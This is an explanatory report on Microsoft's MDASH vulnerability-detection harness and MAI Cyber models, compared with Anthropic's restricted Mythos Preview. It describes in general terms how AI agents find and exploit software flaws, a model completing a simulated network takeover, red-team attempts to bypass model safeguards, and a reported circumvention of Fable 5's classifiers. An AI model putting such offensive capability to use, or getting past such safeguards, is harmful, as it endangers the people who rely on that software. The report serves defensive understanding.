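# MAI Cyber 2 Flash: Microsoft's vulnerability-detection model and its limited release

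## Software vulnerabilities, AI that finds them, and the first restricted release (to April 2026)

MAI Cyber 2 Flash is an AI model that looks for security flaws in software, recommends fixes and helps investigate threats. Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that trains Microsoft's in-house models, developed it, and Microsoft announced it on 17 November 2026 at its Ignite conference. Eligible customers are due to get access from mid-December, but only inside Microsoft's own security products. Anthropic had set the pattern for such limits in April, when it offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. Its reasons concerned how software flaws are found and how long people take to fix them.

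### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. In an invented example, a small company sells appointment software that clinics run on their own servers, and under certain conditions the program shows patients' records to a stranger. One March, a security researcher notices the flaw, which is six years old.

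The researcher writes to the company privately, since a public warning would reach attackers before any repair existed. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers deal with each other, describes what should happen next. The company checks the report, acknowledges it and says when it expects to have a patch (an update that removes the flaw). The researcher may test the patch early. Both sides draft a public notice and agree on a day to publish it. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies suggest a first reply within two or three business days. They also want the company to look for other flaws of the same kind while it repairs the reported one.

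During this process, the flaw gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that dates from 1999. Authorised bodies, many of them software makers, issue the numbers. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that an issuer can reserve a number before the details are final, and that a maker that rejects a finding can challenge the entry, which is then tagged "disputed". The full record normally appears once the flaw is public, so the catalogue lags some weeks or months behind what researchers know.

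Suppose the patch comes out in June, which would fit the industry's convention. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress update from May, describes that convention as disclosure 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The clinics would have run the program all spring without knowing about the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. For that reason, CISA and its partners warn that long secrecy does not necessarily reduce risk.

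The notice is then published, and attackers can learn from it where to look, just as clinics learn what to install. A clinic that doesn't install the update until August has spent two months exposed to a flaw that anyone can read about. Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* notes that the company applies fixes to its cloud services itself, while customers who run its products on their own machines must keep up with the updates.

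Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner. Google's threat researchers track the average time between a flaw's patch and its first exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks begin, on average, before the patch exists. The average covers only exploited flaws, so it does not describe the ordinary vulnerability, which is never attacked.

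### Finding, proving, exploiting, fixing

The company in the example and a criminal who wants its patient records would both start by reading the code and looking for the place where it goes wrong. Specialists call this skill dual use. It creates a problem for the developer of an AI model, because a request to check a file for weaknesses looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report on the model, sorts requests by how often they are innocent. It puts searching for vulnerabilities among uses that are frequently benign, writing exploits (code or procedures that use a vulnerability) in a higher-risk class, and computer worms in a prohibited one.

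Finding a software flaw, proving it and exploiting it are separate abilities, and a person or a model can have one without the others. Finding a flaw yields a suspicion. Proving it means making the program misbehave in a test. Even then, an attacker may have nothing of value. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that such a proof shows a bug is reachable, which is still some way short of causing harm with it. Exploiting the flaw means turning the misbehaviour into something useful, such as control of the machine.

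A model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, helped find vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in early 2026, but according to Anthropic it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Fixing a vulnerability requires different knowledge. The engineer who repairs the appointment software has to stop the leak without preventing receptionists from looking up patients or breaking anything for clinics with unusual set-ups.

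### Models, harnesses and the price of a search

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. It needs a harness to open a code base, run a test or keep track of a hundred suspected flaws. A harness is the software around one or more models that divides the work, supplies tools and checks results. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is an agent. The harness that Anthropic built for its partners maps the code, starts several agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports.

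A test score therefore measures the model and its harness together. ExploitBench, for instance, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component. Cheng and colleagues report that only one model other than Mythos Preview reached the top level, and that it did so on two of the 41 flaws and only inside a proprietary harness. Microsoft, which had early access to Mythos Preview, concluded from its own tests that finding vulnerabilities was only the start of the work, and announced a harness that would combine several models. That harness became known in May under the codename MDASH.

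Developers charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $75 to run, with $50 for input and $25 for output. A thousand such runs over a large product would cost $75,000, whether or not they found any vulnerabilities.

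The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can consider at once. An operating system's code does not fit, so the harness has to split it up, and a flaw that arises between two distant parts is easy to miss unless both are in the window together. A reasoning budget limits the intermediate thinking a model may do before it answers. This thinking also consists of tokens, which developers usually bill as output.

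More tokens tend to produce better results. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute allowed the model 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. At Mythos Preview's input price alone, that many tokens cost $2,500. A count of flaws found therefore means little without a rough idea of how much was spent to find them.

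### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company attributes the model's security skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another flaw, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had executed five million times without detecting the problem.

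The AI Security Institute's outside test supports the claim of a step up, within limits. The test simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

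Anthropic gave two main reasons for holding the model back. First, the abilities that help defenders would also speed up attacks if the model were generally available, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. Second, it expected other developers to catch up, so maintainers of important software would benefit from having the model in the months before then. Cheng and colleagues add that exploit development, more than discovery, worried Anthropic most in internal testing. Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, since its published rules on risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to, according to a footnote in the System Card.

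The scheme for controlled access, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms limited partners to security work. Automated monitors checked for misuse but did not block requests, because Anthropic had vetted the users. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners,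 a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic had meanwhile scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures for the more serious findings suggest where backlogs form.

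| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model rated the finding high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Each row is not strictly a subset of the one above, because some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them. The last figure is low partly because most reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers.

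### Epoch AI's review

Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as formidable, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities and its ability to find them.

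To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end would be a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

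One of those was CyberGym, which gives an AI system a description of a known flaw in an open-source project and asks it to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83% on the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, because the instructions don't make very clear that only the described flaw counts, and frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any flaw is accepted. CyberGym also tests whether a system can prove a flaw exists rather than whether it can find one, since the system is told roughly what to look for.

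Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it used catalogue entries instead. Among 21 notable organisations, high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to Mythos Preview, because spending on the search also rose sharply in the same weeks, partly through Anthropic's credits, and earlier models with the same money might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox version with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version, but the same doubt applies because the comparison includes no measure of effort.

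Evidence on the other side is also limited. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no advance on earlier AI tools, but there may have been little left to find. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

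Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in discovery was unclear, and was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Skill at exploitation seems to help here, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. That could matter a good deal, since people are the bottleneck.

### A general release with safeguards

On 9 June, two days before the review came out, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, which was 40% of Mythos Preview's price. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the security safeguards.

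Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects. When one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

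On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for everyone because it could not check nationality on the spot. The company's own tests indicated that weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier, which also blocks ordinary programming requests more often.

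Security professionals affected by these blocks can apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program has had three levels of access since 6 October, and the Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access level.

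## May 2026: MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities

On 12 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Microsoft presented the harness it had promised, codenamed MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"). According to Microsoft's introductory post, *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the system takes in a code base and returns vulnerabilities that it has already checked and, where possible, proved. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is to run inside MDASH.

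Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built MDASH. Several members came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Windows was a harder problem because its code is private, so language models have not been trained on it, and because many of the rules its parts must follow appear nowhere near the function a model is analyzing. False alarms also take up engineers' time at Microsoft, since an engineer has to deal with every finding.

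### The five stages

MDASH works through a code base in five stages, which Microsoft calls prepare, scan, validate, dedupe and prove.

In the prepare stage, the system indexes the source code so that later agents can look up where a function is and what uses it. It also analyzes past changes to the code and maps where data from outsiders comes in. For the appointment software, the map would include the login page and the search box, but not a script that only the company's own programmers run.

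In the scan stage, agents called auditors read the code along those routes and report candidates. A candidate is a hypothesis with some evidence. For example, an auditor might report that a function may return a patient's record without checking who asked for it.

In the validate stage, a second group of agents, the debaters, argue for and against each candidate. They consider whether an outsider's input could reach the suspect code and whether an attacker could gain anything there. One debater might point out that an earlier function always checks the user's identity. Taesoo Kim, a Team Atlanta veteran who now leads Microsoft's FORGE security labs, describes the roles in Microsoft's July interview *From research to reality*. His team modelled one debater on software developers, who often answer a bug report by insisting that the program is meant to work that way. Another argues as an exploit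 writer would. If the debaters disagree, the majority view prevails, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain so that later stages spend more effort on it.

The dedupe stage merges reports of the same flaw. Several auditors may flag the missing identity check, perhaps in different files, but the company needs only one report about it.

In the prove stage, an agent builds an input and runs the program with it. In Kim's example, the agent creates a document that crashes a PDF viewer. For C and C++ programs, MDASH can use a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program with an error report when it mishandles memory. Some flaws, such as a leak of patients' records, don't cause a crash, so proving them would require other evidence.

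The prove stage does not go as far as exploiting vulnerabilities. Kim said in July that his lab was also working on generating exploits automatically, to judge severity and to test whether a proposed patch stops an attack.

### Why validation is separate from discovery

Microsoft does not expect one agent with one set of instructions to both audit and validate well. An auditor should report anything suspicious, because no later stage will look for a flaw it leaves out, whereas a validator should reject any finding it cannot support.

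A hypothetical example illustrates the benefit of separating auditing from validation. Suppose the auditors report 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real flaws. If engineers received the whole list, only one report in twenty would be real, and they might soon stop reading. If validation keeps 90% of the real flaws and lets through 5% of the false ones, the engineers would instead receive 45 real flaws and about 48 false alarms, so roughly half the reports would be real. Validation would also discard five real flaws.

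Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), a follow-up from June, reports this kind of loss. It examines 52 CyberGym tasks that a newer version of MDASH had failed. In 10 of them, validation had wrongly rejected the intended finding. In one of those 10, the auditor had found the right flaw but described it too vaguely for the validators to confirm a route to it. The scan had missed the flaw in 8 tasks, and in the other 34 the system could not produce a working proof. These proportions may not hold for unfamiliar code, because CyberGym describes the flaw in advance, which makes the scan easier. However, Microsoft says proof is also the main bottleneck in real use.

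### More than 100 agents and several models

MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents. Kim explains that an agent told only to find bugs spends much of its time working out what counts as a bug. It does better with a narrow task, such as looking for flaws similar to a particular past vulnerability. Putting a hundred such tasks in one instruction would not work either, because the model would check each piece of code against all of them and could miss a flaw. MDASH therefore gives each task to a separate agent. Microsoft derived the agents from past CVEs and their patches, and it can add another when it notices a type of flaw that the existing ones overlook.

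A general-purpose agent runs alongside the specialists, and Kim credits it with more than half of the bugs found. Those bugs are mostly shallow, and the specialists look for the deeper ones. One of the Windows flaws from May involved six source files, and the strongest evidence for it was that one of those files also contained a correct version of the same step. An agent reading one file at a time would have had little reason to suspect a flaw.

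MDASH also draws on sources other than language models. Microsoft's engineers can use plugins to add the internal rules of a Windows component, which a model could not have learned in training. Conventional analysis programs trace how the parts of a code base call one another, at a fraction of what a model would cost. Some flaws remain hard to find. Kim mentions side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or other outward behaviour, and errors that can be found only by comparing the code with a formal specification.

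The agents use the most capable models for difficult reasoning. Distilled models, which are smaller and trained to imitate larger ones, handle much of the debate because it requires many calls. A second top model serves as an independent check. Two models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model asked twice, so Microsoft puts more trust in a finding that a debater has tried and failed to refute.

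Some outside evidence suggests that models complement each other. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested eleven models in the same harness. The best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, while 27.2% were solved by at least one of the eleven. Running a single model eleven times would probably produce part of that gap too, since eleven attempts at a task are more likely to succeed than one.

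Microsoft argues that the harness should outlast any model in it. When a new model appears, the company can compare it with the current selection by changing a setting, without altering the plugins or any customer's project settings. *Microsoft Build 2026*, the company's 2 June announcement for developers, adds that a choice of models reduces Microsoft's dependence on any one of them. Ten days later, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, which showed that such dependence was a practical risk.

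### Sixteen vulnerabilities in Windows

When Microsoft announced MDASH, it also disclosed 16 vulnerabilities that its researchers had found with the system in the networking and authentication components of Windows. Ten were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft rated four of the 16 critical and the others important.

| What the flaw could allow | Number |
|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code on the machine | 5 |
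| Putting a service or the machine out of action | 6 |
| Reading information that should stay private | 2 |
| Getting around a security feature | 2 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 1 |

All four critical flaws are in the first row. Microsoft presented the 16 as part of its May update, although two of the critical ones were patched in April, according to the same post. The Record reported that the May update fixed more than 137 vulnerabilities, so MDASH found about a tenth of them.

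Microsoft's security response centre wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that the company had found a larger share of the month's flaws itself than usual, many of them with the help of AI. Findings from MDASH went through the same checks as reports from outside researchers. The results are good evidence that the system can help specialists find serious, previously unknown flaws in code that others have reviewed for years. They are weaker evidence of its efficiency, because Microsoft published neither the cost of the search nor the number of false alarms.

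Microsoft also tested MDASH on code whose vulnerabilities it already knew. One test used a sample device driver from Microsoft's job interviews for security researchers, which contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. Microsoft has never published the driver, so no model should have seen it in training, but this was a single run on a small program written as a test.

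A second test used old versions of two Windows components. MDASH rediscovered 96% of the 28 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed in one of them over five years, and all seven in the other. Microsoft cautioned that the results did not predict how many future flaws the system would find. A plugin that the team wrote to build suitable test files for the first component contributed to the 96% figure. The agents also derive from past CVEs, which may have made past vulnerabilities easier for some of them to find.

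### What CyberGym measures

Microsoft compared MDASH with other systems on CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025. Each of its 1,507 tasks concerns a real vulnerability in one of 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests programs with large numbers of random inputs, found these vulnerabilities, and the projects' maintainers later fixed them.

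The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much information the AI system gets:

- Level 0 supplies only the source code from before the fix.
- Level 1, the default, adds a short description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a crash report that shows where the program failed.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code.

Microsoft used level 1, where the typical description is 24 words long and gives the flaw's type, cause and rough location. The typical code base has nearly 390,000 lines. The system can run the vulnerable program, submit an input, look at the result and try again.

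An input counts as a success if it makes the old version crash under a sanitizer but does not crash the patched version. The second condition excludes crashes caused by something the patch did not fix. The score is the percentage of tasks with a successful input, so MDASH's 88.45% is about 1,333 of the 1,507 tasks.

Reproducing a described flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one. In a real search, the code may contain nothing worth finding, and someone has to decide when to give up. Wang and colleagues measured part of the difference with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given their descriptions and 3.5% without them. The lower figure slightly understates the model's performance because it excludes any other flaws the model may have found instead.

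In its own analysis, Microsoft found that 82% of the cases where MDASH searched the wrong part of the code involved vague descriptions that named no function or file. A search for unknown flaws would have no description at all.

Wang and colleagues think the two skills are connected. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 current projects without hints, and confirmed 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 had also done better at reproduction, so they consider the benchmark a reliable proxy for real-world ability. That is plausible, but a comparison of two models is limited evidence.

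CyberGym also doesn't penalize false alarms. A system can submit many useless inputs for a task and still pass, whereas at Microsoft each false alarm would take up an engineer's time. The validate stage can therefore lose points on the benchmark by rejecting a correct finding, but it gains none for filtering out bad reports.

The tasks are also limited to memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, nearly all of them in C and C++ programs, so the flaw in the appointment software would probably not qualify. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later extension by Berkeley researchers, requires an agent to both find the flaw and write the patch.

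*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce a vulnerability because it memorised the disclosure. Wang and colleagues checked four models for this and found no significant difference between flaws published before and after the models' training data ended. But every task concerns a flaw disclosed by April 2025, so more recent training data could include all of the disclosures.

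### The score and the argument for the harness

MDASH topped the public leaderboard in May. GeekWire listed Mythos Preview second with 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third with 81.8%. A year earlier, the best systems had scored about 20%. MDASH used generally available models, so it beat Mythos Preview without using it. Microsoft took this as a sign that the harness contributes a good deal beyond the models' ability.

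The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the harness, because MDASH differs from the other entries in several ways at once. It combines models, divides the work among many agents and may spend more on each task. Comparing scores for the same model in different harnesses is more informative. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 83.5% in one OpenAI set-up and 85.6% in another, and the leaderboard lists it at 81.8%, a range of almost four points. However, Wang and colleagues found similar success rates when they ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses. None of those was a large system built for this kind of work, and the researchers limited spending to about $2 per task.

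In a closer test in June, Microsoft kept the May version's models, rebuilt much of the pipeline and reached 96.5%. This figure counts any crash, including those caused by flaws other than the intended one. Microsoft then gave the 52 failed tasks to a version with newer models, which solved 19, counted the same way. Much of that gain came from more precise descriptions in the scan stage. So better models still helped inside an improved harness, and Microsoft concluded that the two complement each other.

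A five-point lead or a later eight-point gain shouldn't carry much weight on its own. The security company depthfirst, which has tested systems on the benchmark, argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that some failures stem from mismatches between a task's description, its patch and its expected result. It also says that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than greater skill. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to stress the harness, because the harness was the product it was offering in May and it had no security model of its own then.

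### From private preview to Windows development

In May, Microsoft's security engineers used MDASH, and a small number of customers tested it in a limited private preview that other organisations could sign up to join. Microsoft presented this as a product trial. Anthropic had given the danger of misuse as its reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview, but Microsoft did not give that reason for MDASH.

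On 2 June, Microsoft expanded the preview to "eligible organizations", which had to ask their Microsoft account representative for access. The consulting firm Accenture was among the partners taking part. Microsoft also connected MDASH to Defender, its main security product, where staff can rank the findings alongside information about current threats.

MDASH spread faster inside Microsoft. By mid-June, the teams responsible for Windows, the Azure cloud and identity systems were running it alongside their existing reviews. Its findings appear as alerts next to the code in GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software projects, and can block new versions in the company's internal build system. Microsoft listed ten more vulnerabilities found by MDASH in its June update, two of them rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

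The Windows division then set up its own cloud infrastructure for the system. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published on 9 July, describes how it works. One pipeline scans critical Windows programs and has models from several families debate the possible vulnerabilities. Those that survive the debate go to a separate pipeline, built specifically for Windows, which tries to prove them and removes remaining false alarms. Engineers see the findings only after this step. AI also suggests fixes and selects tests for them, but people assess the findings, decide on the risks and review the code.

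According to Kim, any full-time Microsoft employee can also start MDASH from a laptop, and many projects scan their code with it before a release. Flaws caught this way never reach customers, unlike those found in the May search through old Windows components. Microsoft's researchers later used the system on code from outside the company, and *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes the results for Linux.

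The immediate effect for customers who run Windows on their own machines is more work. In May, Microsoft told them to expect larger monthly updates for some time, and more urgent fixes between those updates.

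## July 2026: MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft's first security model

In July 2026, the best version of MDASH available to customers ran on three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. On 27 July, Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first security model it had trained in-house, to take over most of the OpenAI models' work. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is its successor.

In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Hayete Gallot, who runs the company's security business, promised "world-class security at half the cost". They supported this claim with a CyberGym score and a cost saving, both of which depend on how the new model shares the work with GPT-5.4.

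### A large model that runs like a small one

Microsoft first trained a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch and used it as the base for MAI-Code-1-Flash, which specialises in programming. It then created MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by fine-tuning MAI-Code-1-Flash for security, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes a text-only model with a context window of 256,000 tokens. A typical code base in CyberGym has nearly 390,000 lines. Assuming ten tokens a line, it would fill this window about 15 times, so MDASH still has to select which code to give the model.

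The model has 137 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output, but it uses only about 5 billion of them for any one token. It is a sparse mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many smaller networks, called "experts", and a routing step picks only a few of them for each token.

Having few active parameters makes a model cheaper to run because each one requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With 5 billion active parameters, the model needs about 10 billion operations per token. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 274 billion, or 27 times as many. Using only some of them lets the same processors handle far more code in an hour.

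The design saves much less memory than computation, because all 137 billion parameters have to stay loaded in case the next token needs any of the experts. It is most efficient when many requests share the same machines, as when a hundred agents scan a large product.

### Training data

Microsoft trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026). The sources include public code on GitHub, Wikipedia, web pages that Bing's crawler collected between February 2024 and December 2025, and private datasets under confidential agreements. Training began in March 2026, and some of the data is as recent as May.

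Much of this material came with the two earlier models. For the security model, Microsoft added tasks in four kinds of work: preparing a code base, scanning it for vulnerabilities, building a proof and writing a patch. AI models generated some of these tasks because people had not produced enough good examples.

The company also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. It ran this training in environments with real, executable software. Security work suits the method because a program can often check the result, for example by testing whether an input crashes the software.

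Some of the training prompts came from users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, who had Free, Pro or Pro+ accounts and had not opted out. Microsoft says it filtered out identifying information and used only the prompts and their context, and that the new model wrote its own answers.

Suleyman and Gallot call data the company's "deepest advantage". They cite more than 100 trillion security signals a day from Microsoft's products and a long record of real exploits and repairs. But Microsoft names neither as a source in the data summary, and it answers "No" to a question about sources outside the form's standard categories. The summary doesn't detail where the security tasks came from, so they may draw on those records. It is therefore unknown how much of the model's skill comes from data that only Microsoft has.

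### Safety testing and limits

Microsoft intends the model to be used inside MDASH to find, rank and repair vulnerabilities, and treats any other use as out of scope. It trained the model to do defensive tasks such as patching and to avoid offensive ones such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to forget material on subjects a code scanner doesn't need, including weapons and self-harm.

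Microsoft started with cautious safeguards, while some developers loosen them on security models so that professionals don't run into constant refusals. Microsoft says that requests that are ambiguous or lack context may trigger the safeguards, even if the user is a defender with a legitimate purpose. The company may relax them as it learns more. Anthropic had started with similarly cautious safeguards on Fable 5, which blocked some harmless requests.

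Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models, first ran benchmarks for dangerous skills, such as writing malware, on machines with no connection to the internet or to Microsoft's live systems. An automated system then tried to get the model to bypass its safeguards, drawing on more than a million earlier adversarial conversations. Human experts looked for hidden abilities and tested the model in realistic workflows, partly to see whether several outputs could be combined into an attack. Finally, an outside assessor, which Microsoft does not name, reported no findings of critical severity.

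The card describes the testing in more detail than the results. Microsoft doesn't give the share of attacks that got past the safeguards or say whether the assessor found any less serious problems. It does publish scores for the model on its own, run in a simple harness with command-line access.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
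| CyberSecEval4 | Understanding threat intelligence | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Analysing malware | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The full process of an automated security system | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Generating exploits for kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three |

The zeros on ExploitGym suggest that the model alone would be little help to someone trying to break into an operating system or a browser. But Microsoft tested the version with safety training, so the model may have refused some tasks it could have attempted. The CVEBench score also shows that it can exploit some web applications.

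Microsoft trained and tested the model mainly in English and says it may perform worse in other languages. The company also says the model's reports and patches can be wrong, and tells developers to test them before relying on them.

### Sharing the work with GPT-5.4

Suleyman and Gallot state that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, leaving the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* puts the model's share at roughly 95% of the work, in a passage that cites David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security. According to the model card, Microsoft replaced 80% of the existing models in MDASH.

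The three figures can all be right if they measure different things. Suppose MDASH had exactly 100 agents and Microsoft switched the 80 busiest to the new model. Those 80 could handle 90% of the tasks. The difference between 90% and 95% still matters for cost, because GPT-5.4 would get a tenth of the work in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

Scanning involves a lot of routine reading. In the appointment software, an agent might search hundreds of functions for a missing identity check, and most of them would be fine. A small model can do this cheaply. GPT-5.4 is better used to investigate a suspected flaw that depends on how six files interact.

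Microsoft hasn't published how MDASH decides that a task is hard. The small model's training included building proofs, but the model card doesn't list proving among its jobs, which include discovery, validation, triage and patching. In June, Microsoft found that most of MDASH's failures on CyberGym came at the prove stage. GPT-5.4 may therefore do much of the proving, but this is a guess.

The arrangement reduces Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models more than its dependence on them. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* points out that the company still relies on OpenAI for complex reasoning. If GPT-5.4 became unavailable, routine work could continue, but MDASH would need another strong model for difficult cases.

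### Half of which bill?

The launch post opens by promising performance "at 50% of the cost of leading models", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used almost the same words. Further down, Suleyman and Gallot specify that the new set-up costs half as much as MDASH's previous best set-up, which used three OpenAI models. Gallot's separate announcement, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, puts the saving at "almost 50%". Neither post compares the cost with that of running Mythos 5 or another company's system.

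Suppose a scan used to cost $100 and now costs $50, and GPT-5.4 does the hard tenth of the tasks exactly as before. That tenth must have cost less than $50 of the original $100, because the new $50 covers it in full as well as the small model's work on everything else.

| Cost of the hard tenth, before and after | Other tasks before | Other tasks now | Saving on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
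| $10 | $90 | $40 | 56% |
| $25 | $75 | $25 | 67% |
| $40 | $60 | $10 | 83% |

The first row is unlikely, because it assumes that a hard task costs no more than an average one. In the last row, a hard task costs six times as much as an easy one, and the small model would be so cheap that making it free would save only another $10. Saving more than that would require sending fewer tasks to GPT-5.4 or paying less for each.

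Price limits how often a company can scan its code. Weston told Axios that Microsoft built a smaller model to make large code bases cheaper to scan, and at half the price a company could check twice as much code on the same budget. Two days after the launch, Suleyman (2026) predicted in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that the whole industry would turn to getting more out of each token. Cheaper scanning may also give engineers more findings to handle.

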